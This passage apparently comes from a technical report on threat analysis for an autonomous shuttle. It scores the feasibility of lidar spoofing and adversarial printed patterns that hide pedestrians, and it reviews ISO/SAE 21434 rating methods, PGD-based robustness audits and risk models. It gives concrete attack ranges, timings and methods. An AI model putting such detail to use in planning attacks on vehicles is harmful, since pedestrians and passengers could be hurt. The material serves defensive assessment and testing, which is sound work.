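| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
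| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 81% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 73% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

Against the Livox lidar, the attack covered nearly the whole distance that matters for the shuttle. Higher speeds did not make it less effective, and at 60 km/h it still worked in 96% of measurements between 20 and 30 m. Sato and colleagues take 20 m as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. A vehicle with the shuttle's half-second delay would need 28 m to stop, so the attacker could end the attack even earlier.

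The Hesai lidar is one of the newer models that mark their pulses, and Sato and colleagues developed a separate attack to get around this. It worked well at long range. But between 20 and 30 m, the system missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the 50% is not evidence that the attack still worked there. The attack equipment needed the lidar's pulses for timing and sometimes failed to pick them up.

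The lasers can run for much longer than 2.8 seconds. In stationary tests, Sato and colleagues kept up the attack on the Hesai AT128 for more than 100 seconds. Aiming at a moving lidar is the difficult part, and they made it easier by using a straight, flat road and assuming that the attacker knew the lidar's height. When they hid an obstacle from a self-driving vehicle in a test, they had to limit its speed to 5 km/h for safety.

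The equipment can also create a false obstacle, such as a wall. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h and was 20–30 m from the false wall, the equipment added about 1,000 false lidar points on average. This attack requires a lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, which many newer models don't have.

These experiments attacked only the lidar. If the shuttle brakes for an object that either sensor detects, the attacker also has to deceive the camera during the same 2.8 seconds. Hiding the pedestrian from the camera between 60 and 40 m and from the lidar between 40 and 20 m would not work, because the other sensor could detect her in each interval.

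## Scoring how feasible an attack is

Two attackers may want to cause the same collision, but using a roadside laser takes far more time, skill and equipment than using a printed pattern. In a TARA, analysts express this difference as an attack feasibility rating, from very low to high. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for setting the rating, and the most detailed one adds up points for the effort an attack needs. The total is called the attack potential, so a high attack potential means low feasibility.

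### The attack-potential table

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the example values from the standard:

| Factor | Grades and points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Specialist expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item or component | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
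| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

| Total | Feasibility |
| --- | --- |
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a methodology for evaluating the security of IT products, now in a new edition (ISO/IEC, 2026). EVITA, an earlier automotive research project, used a similar table, and *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* explains its grades. For example, restricted information is shared between organisations, while the next grade covers information that stays inside one. An attacker can get specialised equipment without much effort, but bespoke equipment has to be specially made.

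Elapsed time covers finding a weakness as well as developing and applying the attack. Its score rises from 4 to 17 points after the first month. An attack that takes five weeks therefore can't get a high feasibility rating, even if a layman could carry it out with a household printer.

### From feasibility to risk

The risk value that combines feasibility and impact runs from 1 to 5. The standard's example matrix gives these values for the two highest impact ratings:

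| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A moderate impact leads to a risk of 3 only if feasibility is high, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). A risk of 3 can therefore mean a fatal collision that is hard to cause or a small loss that is easy to cause. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility. Breier and Hou report that companies commonly reduce risks of 3 or more.

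### Scores for the shuttle

These are plausible scores for five attacks on the shuttle:

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the camera | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 17 | Medium |
| Same pattern, after someone publishes the design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | High |
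| New laser attack hides her from the lidar | 17 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 36 | Very low |
| Same laser attack, built from published plans | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21 | Low |
| Traffic cone stops the shuttle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |

For the new pattern, the table assumes an expert who needs up to a month, has restricted information about the network and uses an ordinary printer. If fooling the camera were enough to cause a collision, the impact would be severe and the risk would be 4. This is consistent with the high risk that Pavlitska and colleagues assigned to a sticker.

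The moderate rating for the window is debatable. The shuttle follows a public route and passes 48 times a day, so another analyst might call the window easy, which would make the total 14 and keep feasibility at medium. An unlimited window would make the total 13, which raises feasibility to high and the risk to 5. The choice between medium and high therefore depends on how the analyst describes access to a public street.

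Industry users have had this problem too. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) discuss the standard's limits in producing realistic and consistent ratings. They found that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently, as Breier and Hou report. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues propose estimating the window by simulation instead of expert judgement. For the shuttle, a simulation could measure how often and for how long an attacker has a clear view of the camera or lidar. The analyst would still have to decide whether the window means the seconds an attacker has beside the road or the months an attacker has with a bought vehicle in a garage.

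The knowledge score can also be disputed. Breier and Hou recommend treating knowledge as public unless there is evidence that an attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a spare unit. Under this rule, the new pattern loses three points. If its window of opportunity is also rated easy, it gets 11 points and a high feasibility rating.

Building the laser equipment for the first time takes more effort. The table assumes up to six months of work by experts in several fields, though the attacker can identify the lidar from its appearance and buy one to practise on. Published plans would reduce the effort, but the attacker would still have to build and aim the equipment.

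To cause a collision, the attacker may need both attacks at once. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* describes EVITA's rule that a combined attack gets the lowest feasibility rating among its parts. Under this rule, the published pattern and the published laser attack would together get a low rating, and the risk would be 3. However, the rule doesn't include the extra difficulty of making both work during the same 2.8 seconds. If the analyst scores the whole path again and rates the window of opportunity as difficult, the total is 27 and the risk falls to 2.

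The lidar justifies this reduction only if it would have detected the pedestrian. One of the lidar systems that Sato and colleagues tested often missed a pedestrian at 20–30 m even without an attack. The carmaker shouldn't count the lidar as lowering the collision risk until it has measured how often its own lidar detects pedestrians at those distances.

The traffic cone scores zero points, and the shuttle's impact table rates a stranded vehicle as severe for operation, so the cone's risk is 5, higher than the new pattern's 4. A carmaker that ranked threats by this number alone would deal with cones before hidden pedestrians. Keeping safety and operational risks in separate lists avoids this.

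Breier and Hou offer a way to drop attacks from the analysis. One path "dominates" another if it can cause all the same damage and isn't harder on any of the five factors. If the attacker wants to stop the service, the cone dominates a laser that projects a false wall, so testing the laser for that goal adds little. But the laser can also make a moving shuttle brake abruptly, and the cone dominates it for that goal only if a cone can cause equally hard braking.

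### Scoring the attack that needs least

Analysts can underestimate an attack's feasibility by scoring a sophisticated version when a simpler one works as well. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) shows this with an attacker inside a vehicle's internal network. In the simulation, a small electric vehicle with a lane-keeping system travelled at 20 km/h while the attacker falsified its reported position in the lane, keeping the data close to what the monitoring software would expect.

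One version of the attacker had the vehicle's design data. The other had only recordings of normal network traffic and fitted a statistical model to them. Both pushed the vehicle about 1.25 m off course, more than the 0.9 m from the centre to the edge of the lane, and kept it outside the lane for about 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds under attack. The scores were nevertheless far apart:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
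| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has design data | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |
| Has recorded traffic only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |

An analyst who knew only the first version would have put the risk at 3 instead of 5. Analysts can make the same error with perception. If a pattern designed on a freely available network also fools the shuttle's camera, an analyst who assumes the attacker must steal the shuttle's own network will rate the attack as harder than it is.

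The experiment also shows that the five factors don't include the chance of detection. On the standard's scale, the stealthy attack with recorded traffic had the same risk as four cruder attacks, such as random position values. Seven monitors raised alarms for at most 2.4% of the stealthy attack's data, whereas the best monitor for each crude attack flagged between 66% and 100%. ud din and Ahmed therefore add a factor to one of the standard's example formulas:

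R = 1 + I × F × E

I and F are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of the attack's data that the best monitor misses. The risk score of the stealthy attack stays close to 5, but that of an attack that freezes the reported position falls from 5 to 2.35.

That reduction is too generous without evidence that the vehicle can respond in time. The frozen position took the simulated vehicle up to 64 m off course, even though the best monitor flagged about two-thirds of the data. On the shuttle, an alarm during a 2.8-second attack helps only if it makes the vehicle brake early enough. The carmaker should therefore measure how many collisions the monitor prevents, rather than how much of the data it flags.

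### Two simpler ratings

The standard's simplest method bases the feasibility rating only on the attack vector, meaning how close the attacker must get to the target. An attack over a network is rated high, an adjacent one medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. Costantino and colleagues preferred the attack-potential method for their example because it seemed the most complete.

The third method borrows the exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws:

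E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs and U for whether a user must do something. Each factor is a number below 1, and easier conditions give higher numbers. An exploitability of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. Breier and Hou calculate that the exploitability of an attack with a physical vector is at most 0.91, however simple the attack is. Either method therefore gives the same rating to reading data through an unprotected debug port and extracting a key from a well-protected chip.

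It isn't clear which vector applies to a printed pattern at the roadside. "Physical" would give very low feasibility and a risk of 2 for a severe impact, whereas "adjacent" would give medium feasibility and a risk of 4. For a complex attack that needs no privileges or user action, the CVSS score would be 0.52 with "physical" and 1.62 with "adjacent". Breier and Hou, who write mainly about attacks on chips, acknowledge that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility.

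Costantino and colleagues cite a Coventry University study which found that the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. A threat model should state which method produced its ratings, because "low feasibility" could mean that the attack is difficult or only that the attacker must be nearby.

### How much the scale matters

Even analysts who choose the attack-potential method may assign different points. In a power-window example, Costantino and colleagues give each factor 1 to 4 points and reserve the high rating for totals of 5 or less, so only an attack with the lowest grade on every factor can be rated high. The shuttle's new pattern would get 11 points on this scale, making its feasibility low instead of medium.

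Oberti and colleagues argue that the standard's weights can't be adapted to vehicle networks and can lead to misleading results. But Breier and Hou point out that the weights are only examples in an informative annex, so a company may change them. This makes ratings from different suppliers harder to compare, so the carmaker should agree a scale with its network supplier before either starts scoring.

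HEAVENS, an earlier automotive method that many companies still use, leaves out elapsed time on the grounds that it is not a "first-order parameter". Analysts give each of the other four factors 0 to 3 points, so the total runs from 0 to 12. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting's *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* tests whether HEAVENS gives similar ratings to the attack-potential method. It treats HEAVENS totals of 0–3 as high feasibility, 4–6 as medium, 7–9 as low and 10–12 as very low.

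Four factors with four grades each give 256 combinations. The two methods agreed on 189 (74%). HEAVENS rated feasibility lower in 12 cases and higher in 55. Röttgermann and colleagues call these results very convincing, since only the 12 lower ratings could cause a company to overlook a necessary countermeasure.

The comparison doesn't show that elapsed time is unimportant, because time never varied independently. Röttgermann and colleagues set the time score for the attack-potential method to half the sum of the other four factors. This left out quick attacks that need experts and slow attacks that need little besides time. For example, someone who buys a vehicle and spends five months in a garage showing pictures to its camera might need only proficient skills, public knowledge and standard equipment. The published scale gives this attack 20 points and a low rating, but HEAVENS gives it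 1 point and a high rating.

The reported result that the methods never differ by more than one level is also wrong. An attack that needs an expert, confidential knowledge and specialised equipment but has an unlimited window gets 17 points before time is counted. Adding half of that for time gives 25.5 points, which means very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives the same attack 5 points, which means medium feasibility, two levels higher.

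The time scale in the comparison also differs from the one that Breier and Hou list. Röttgermann and colleagues give 1 point for a month and 4 for six months, and they cite a table "I.7". The published standard has eight annexes, A to H, so this table probably comes from a draft. The choice of scale makes a large difference to the shuttle's new pattern if only the preparation time changes:

| Preparation time | Published scale | Scale in the comparison | HEAVENS |
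| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1 day | 13, high | 13, high | 5, medium |
| Up to 1 week | 14, medium | 13, high | 5, medium |
| Up to 1 month | 17, medium | 14, medium | 5, medium |
| Up to 6 months | 30, very low | 17, medium | 5, medium |
| Up to 3 years | 32, very low | 23, low | 5, medium |

HEAVENS can't distinguish a pattern that takes a day to make from one that takes years. The published scale can, but it may exaggerate the difference. A doctoral student or a state agency can easily spend five months on an attack, so a feasibility rating of very low would understate the risk from them. When the estimated time is close to a month, the carmaker should score the attack as taking less than a month and as taking more, then use the higher feasibility rating unless it can justify the longer time.

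### First discovery and later repetition

The new pattern scores 17 points and its published copy only 4, although the shuttle is the same. The standard's time score covers both discovering and applying an attack, but analysts rate it against what experts know on the day of the assessment. A single publication can therefore lower both the time and expertise scores, and AI tools may lower them further.

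The same attack can receive every rating on the feasibility scale, depending on whether the attacker develops the method or repeats it, and on their access to the hardware. Breier and Hou scored four hardware attacks for both kinds of attacker. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a check on start-up or update software. It gets 27 points for the attacker who develops it, which is very low feasibility. A follower who repeats it on a spare unit gets 11 points, which is high feasibility. The rating is medium for a follower in a workshop and low for a stranger who has to get at someone else's vehicle.

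Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, evaluators of smart cards and similar devices rate the two kinds of effort separately. "Identification" is the effort to create an attack and show that it works, and "exploitation" is the effort to use it on another device once the method is known. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction.

Splitting the score would suit the shuttle well. A state or a competitor might pay to discover the pattern, while a prankster would wait until someone published it and then print it. The carmaker could record 17 points for discovering the pattern and 4 for repeating it, and name the attackers it expects in each case. Even two scores may be too few. Breier and Hou cite work by Schröder and Breier on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort.

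When a company needs one rating for a decision, Breier and Hou recommend scoring the follower. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so a method that is secret when the shuttle enters service may be public for most of the shuttle's life. They make an exception if there is evidence that each follower would have to repeat the difficult work. They also give no credit for a component's resistance until the supplier provides suitable evidence, and a description of the countermeasures doesn't count.

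This approach could produce too many high ratings. Breier and Hou tested their method only on ten published attacks that had all succeeded, so they couldn't show how often the method would require evidence for attacks that would have failed. The exception also matters more for perception than for a chip, because many published patterns don't carry over to another network, and a follower then has to redo much of the design. The carmaker can print the published patterns and try them on the shuttle. If none works, it has a reason to add points for time and expertise, at least until someone publishes a better pattern.

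### Targets for suppliers in the draft ISO/SAE PAS 8475

A feasibility rating describes an attack on the current design, but a carmaker also has to tell its supplier how difficult the attack should become. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which a committee began work on in 2022, is meant to help with this. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. However, DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) lists the July 2026 edition as a draft, and Breier and Hou described the document as under publication in October.

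In the draft, a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) sets how thoroughly engineers have to work, and a targeted attack feasibility (TAF) sets how difficult an attack should be once protective measures are in place. The two are separate, so a team could work very thoroughly on a measure that stops only simple attacks.

ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example with four cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs). According to Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475*, the draft reduces them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. Analysts assign a CAL to each security goal based on the impact and the attack vector. The requirements that follow from the goal inherit its level, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. The level can also determine who reviews the work. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (2025), Wooderson proposes no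 mandatory assessment at CAL1, an assessor from outside the team at CAL2, and one independent of the whole department at CAL3.

Basing the assurance level on the attack vector can underrate attacks on perception. The example in the 2021 standard gives physical attacks the lowest level for each impact rating, which is CAL1 for a major impact and CAL2 for a severe one. If the final document keeps this approach and analysts classify a phantom obstacle at the roadside as a physical attack with a major impact, nobody would have to assess the shuttle's protection against it under Wooderson's proposal. The carmaker can still choose a higher level, and it should do so when the attacker needs only access to a public street.

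TAF appears in an informative annex, so companies don't have to use it. In Lightman's example, a customer buys a component to go behind a secure gateway. The customer asks for TAF 1 on the component's communication path, which means protective measures must reduce the attack's feasibility to medium. The supplier can choose the measures, and the customer doesn't have to reveal the design of the whole item.

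The shuttle's carmaker could also ask for TAF 1 against published patterns that hide a pedestrian from the camera. Such a pattern now gets 4 points, and a medium rating requires at least 14. If the supplier retrains the network so that none of the published patterns works, an attacker has to design a new one, and the score returns to 17. The supplier then meets the target, but only until someone publishes a pattern that fools the retrained network. The agreement should state whether the target applies to the first attacker or to a follower, and who has to act when a new pattern appears.

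## Turning the threat model into adversarial tests

A feasibility rating helps a carmaker decide which attacks to test. A tester still has to decide how large to print a pattern, where to put it and what counts as a failure. AI systems have far too many possible inputs to test them all (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, 2022), so the tester uses the fields of the threat model to narrow the choice.

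### From fields to settings

| Field | Test setting | Example: hiding a pedestrian from the shuttle's camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Loss function and pass criterion | Lower the network's confidence that she is there; the shuttle passes if it detects her in time |
| Access | Kind of change allowed | A printed pattern at the roadside, no change to the image data |
| Knowledge | White-box, transfer or query-limited attack | Transfer from a substitute network |
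| Time | Computing budget and number of frames | A month of preparation, one pattern for all 85 frames |

A loss function gives the number that an attack algorithm is designed to raise or lower. The algorithm can lower the network's confidence in a pedestrian to hide her, or raise its confidence in a patch of empty road to make it detect a pedestrian who isn't there. If the goal is to make the shuttle read a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit, the algorithm has to raise the score for the 100 km/h class, and the tester shouldn't count other wrong answers as successes.

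The pass criterion should be based on how the vehicle works. If the shuttle's tracker needs six detections in a row, the shuttle passes the hiding test when the network detects the pedestrian six times in a row before the shuttle comes within 20.7 m of them. It passes the phantom test if the network never detects the phantom six times in a row.

The attacker's access determines whether the attack algorithm searches for one printed pattern or a separate change to every frame. To test poisoning, the tester has to alter the training data and train a new network.

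*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, from the standards body ETSI, lists gradient-based techniques separately from those that require no knowledge of the model. A gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, and calculating it exactly requires the network's weights. Without the weights, the tester can run a transfer test, designing the attack on a substitute network and trying it on the real one. If the attacker can only query the network, the software library in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) can estimate the gradient from a set number of predictions. For an attacker at the kerb, the tester should cap that number at 1,440, one for each time the shuttle passes in 30 days.

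The attacker's preparation time determines how long the search may run and how many substitute models the tester should try. An hour with a standard tool poorly represents an expert who has a month to prepare. An intruder who alters live images, however, has only the 33 ms between frames, so a test that spends ten seconds on each image would not represent that attacker.

### Worst-case error within a budget

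When the attacker can alter the image data, testers usually want to know the worst-case error within a perturbation budget:

E(ε) = (1/n) × Σ max e(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every image

The attacker adds a change δᵢ to each of n images xᵢ, whose correct answer is yᵢ. The error e is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The budget ε is often the most that any single pixel may change. E(ε) is the share of images that the attacker can make the network misread without exceeding the budget.

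Testers can't check every possible change, so they search for harmful ones. The best-known method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and trims the total change back to the budget after each step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) suggests that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand other attacks that use only gradients. Its best networks resisted transferred attacks much better than they did the strongest gradient attacks.

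PGD may miss some input changes that cause errors, so the worst-case error rate is at least as high as the rate it finds. For example, if a network classifies 60% of signs correctly under PGD, its worst-case accuracy is 60% or lower.

The threat model must also justify the perturbation budget, ε. Researchers often keep ε small so that a person wouldn't notice the change, but nobody watches the shuttle's camera images as it drives. An intruder who alters those images has a reason to keep the change small only if monitoring software would detect a larger one.

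### Patterns that must work across distance, angle and light

A sticker doesn't fit this formula well. It can change the pixels it covers completely, but it can't change the others, and the same sticker has to work in every frame. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced "expectation over transformation" for this problem, because attacks designed for a single image tend to fail when the viewpoint changes. The algorithm looks for a change that works well on average over many random views. For a printed pattern, the worst-case error becomes:

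E = max over p in P of the average over t in T of e(t(x, p), y)

P is the set of patterns the attacker could print and place, T is the set of viewing conditions, and t(x, p) is the camera image that results from pattern p under viewing condition t. The tester has to choose P and T instead of ε. The size and position of the pattern come from the threat model, and the distances, angles and light come from the operational design domain.

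An average is useful for designing a pattern but can mislead as a test result. Suppose a pattern hides the pedestrian in 90% of frames. If the other 10% all fall between 28 and 24 m, the network detects the pedestrian about eight times in a row and the shuttle stops. If those frames are spread evenly, the network never detects the pedestrian six times in a row. *AdvScene* (2026) also distinguishes designing a pattern from evaluating it, and tests one fixed pattern under controlled changes of view in a reconstruction of a real scene.

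Published tests can be hard to apply to a vehicle because of the distances they use. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance to a printed pattern increased from 0 to 9 m. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports how long a pedestrian with an A4 pattern on their chest stays undetected as the camera approaches from 20 m. This is a good measure for a vehicle, but the shuttle can no longer stop in time from 20 m. If the shuttle's camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, an A4 sheet is about 17 pixels wide at 20.7 m and 6 pixels wide at 60 m.

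The person in that test wears the pattern, as do the volunteers in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. Wearing it suits an attacker who wants to evade a surveillance camera or stage an accident. An attacker who wants the shuttle to hit a stranger can't expect the stranger to wear it, so for that attack the tester should put the pattern on a poster or board near the crossing.

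A test needs a comparison without the attack, because any board placed in front of a pedestrian can hide her. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises studies that present isolated successes. Its own tests use life-sized cardboard people and a screen that displays the patterns in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They also include a black screen and random noise to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the screen.

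The number of runs also matters. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* uses 20 runs for each combination of distance and angle. If an attack fails in all 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes about 60 runs without a success.

Lighting conditions multiply the number of combinations to test. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combines an altered stop sign with severe sun glare, and finds that a small change in the sun's height can have a large effect on perception. A tester should also film an unaltered sign in the same glare, because otherwise they may blame the attack for errors caused by the glare.

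Testing every pattern on a track would take too long. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), the experimenters first used digital tests and a television screen to narrow the candidates to a few dozen signs. They then chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them on a test track in the Negev desert.

### The BSI, ZF and TÜViT audit

BSI, the supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT) tried such a procedure on a traffic-sign classifier. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues derived 50 requirements from existing safety and security standards and applied three of them. They considered ten driving functions and chose a system that shows traffic signs to the driver, mainly because it was simple to test. They rated its relevance to safety as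 low, compared with high for detecting road users.

The audit has three steps for each requirement:

1. Choose the parameters to suit the use case, with domain experts if necessary, and justify them.
2. Describe the audit procedure, which may be a measurement or a review of documents.
3. Give a verdict of pass or fail.

One requirement is that performance stay within the allowed worst-case error. Alagarswamy and colleagues required accuracy above 90% and chose heavy rain as the worst case because it is common in Germany. They simulated the rain on 2,580 images. They then repeated the audit with a PGD attack instead of rain.

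| Worst case | Accuracy | Required | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated heavy rain | About 79% | Above 90% | Fail |
| PGD with a budget of 0.3 | About 21% | Above 90% | Fail |

The network met the other two requirements. Its training and test data were separate, and heat maps for 60 images per class showed that it based its decisions on the middle of the picture, where the sign is. Sensible heat maps therefore don't show that a network can withstand rain or an attack.

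Domain experts in this audit must justify the 90% and the choice of worst case, which Alagarswamy and colleagues describe as examples that depend on the operational design domain and the level of automation. The experts must also judge whether the simulated raindrops are realistic in strength and shape. Alagarswamy and colleagues don't ask for a similar judgement of the PGD budget or give a reason for choosing 0.3.

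An expert on the shuttle would probably also object to using accuracy as the measure, because the classifier distinguishes 43 kinds of German sign. On a test with equal numbers of each, a network could misread every stop sign and still score almost 98%.

The auditors had trained the classifier, a standard network, without using altered images to make it more robust. Its scores are weak evidence about commercial products, but they show that the procedure can produce a clear verdict. BSI called the project a first step towards a technical guideline. In January 2025, a UN working party received BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*.

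### Which attacker the PGD test represents

PGD requires the neural network's weights, and the auditors applied it to images the camera had already taken. On the shuttle, the equivalent attacker would be an intruder in the internal network who also has a copy of the weights. That intruder has easier options, such as replacing the neural network's output, which disturbed the steering most in Nguyen and colleagues' robot-car experiment.

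The perturbation budget of 0.3 is also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, every pixel can change by up to 30% of the full range. Tests on colour photographs commonly use about 0.03.

Even so, the result doesn't set a limit on what a sticker can do. A black sticker on white paint changes some pixels by almost the full range and leaves the rest unchanged. A network could withstand PGD at 0.3 and still misread a sign with a sticker on it, or fail under PGD and read that sign correctly. The audit also started with pictures that contained a sign, so it didn't cover attacks that stop the preceding detector from finding one.

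The main problem is that PGD is a digital attack, and Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks pose a larger threat and are more important to test. They recommend repeating the most interesting tests with real hardware. For the shuttle, the PGD figure is most useful for comparing two versions of the same network.

### DEKRA's requirement with blanks

Wallace Ruiz, in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a 2026 presentation from the testing company DEKRA, proposes a requirement that would make such choices explicit. It states that a given adversarial pattern, within a given perturbation boundary, must not cause a prediction error above a given error boundary. The evaluator fills in the three blanks:

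| Blank | In the BSI, ZF and TÜViT audit | For the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial pattern | PGD | A printed pattern near a crossing |
| Perturbation boundary | 0.3 | One A1 sheet in any printable colours, which doesn't cover the pedestrian |
| Error boundary | Less than 10% of signs misread | Six detections in a row before 20.7 m |

The proposal would use SESIP, a security certification scheme for connected devices and their components. At SESIP level 2, the evaluator would use random changes or publicly available tools. Level 3 would require state-of-the-art attacks designed for the field, and levels 4 and 5 would require formal or semi-formal arguments that the network is robust.

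Level 2 covers both random noise, which doesn't represent an attacker trying to cause an error, and public tools, which include PGD. Two laboratories could therefore certify very different networks at this level. The levels also rank attacks by sophistication, not by how likely someone is to use them. A published pattern is easy to repeat, even if designing it required a level 3 attack. Formal arguments are hard to apply to roadside patterns, because the set of possible views has no simple mathematical limit like ε.

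Wallace Ruiz lists what is missing, including a catalogue of attack methods and requirements for adversarial testing and retraining. The blanks also don't cover the attacker's knowledge or time, so a certificate should state both separately.

SESIP appeals to suppliers because they can certify a component once and reuse the certificate in several products. That works for a secure boot program, but a detection network's error boundary depends on the vehicle and its speed.

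### Ranking attacks with FRAME

A carmaker with a long list of possible attacks has to decide which to test first. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a largely automated method. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, the possible harm and one chosen attacker, such as an employee or a customer. A language model adapts the wording of the questions to the system. FRAME then scores how feasible each attack is for that attacker and looks up its success rates in published research on similar systems. It keeps digital and physical attacks separate until it combines them:

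L = 1 − (1 − F₁R₁) × (1 − F₂R₂)

L is the likelihood of a successful attack, F is feasibility, and R is the published success rate. The label 1 denotes digital attacks and 2 denotes physical attacks. FRAME multiplies L by an impact score to get a risk from 0 to 10. If the attacker can see only the system's decisions, FRAME sets the risk of white-box attacks to zero.

For vehicles, published success rates are the least reliable input to L. Suppose an attacker wants to hide a traffic sign from the shuttle. The digital attack has a feasibility of 0.1 and a success rate of 90%, and the physical attack has a feasibility of 0.8. If the physical success rate is 51.6%, the average from the original papers that Wang and colleagues examined, L is 0.47. If it is the 6.67% that they measured on commercial cars, L falls to 0.14.

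The risk scores also depend on which attacker the carmaker has in mind. If it fills in the questionnaire for a stranger at the kerb who is assumed to have no access to the network, white-box attacks get a risk of zero. But the stranger may have bought a vehicle and copied its network, and the carmaker would need a second questionnaire to cover that case.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems, including a model that ranks product reviews and one that steers satellite beams, but no vehicles. Three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They rated FRAME's answers instead of ranking the attacks themselves, which makes agreement more likely. They also suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, which would be essential for the shuttle.

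FRAME can also recalculate the risk after adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked inputs. Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by the attack's success rate after this training, so a score of 6.0 and a rate of 30% give 1.8. This exaggerates the benefit, because the old score already includes the original success rate. If that rate was 60%, halving it to 30% should halve the risk to about 3.0. FRAME is reasonable for a first ordering of the shuttle's list, but not for deciding when a defence is good enough.

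### Whether robustness is worth its cost

A failed test isn't by itself enough reason for a carmaker to pay for a more robust network. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. Such models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

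Their cost model assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that attacks don't affect the robust one, which makes only its ordinary errors. Ignoring the training cost, and if an error costs the same with or without an attacker, the two models break even when

z = A × p

A is the normal model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy the robust model loses. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

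Attacks on the shuttle would be much rarer. If one in a million encounters with a pedestrian were an attack, a robust network that made more than about one additional error per million encounters would add more errors than it prevented. A shuttle whose network resists adversarial patterns but misses more ordinary pedestrians could easily injure more people than the attacks would.

The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful, though. An ordinary miss often lasts a frame or two and does no harm, while a successful attack lasts until the shuttle can no longer stop. If an attack error does 1,000 times as much harm on average, weighting the errors by harm in the same formula gives an acceptable loss of accuracy of about 0.1 percentage points for the robust network. The value of p also isn't fixed, because more people will try an attack once they know it works.

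Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks on a model's inputs as impractical for an average company, because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. They make an exception for products that let a customer extract the model, such as antivirus software. They rate attacks with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic. None of their eight case studies involves a vehicle, but vehicles fit the exception for extractable models.

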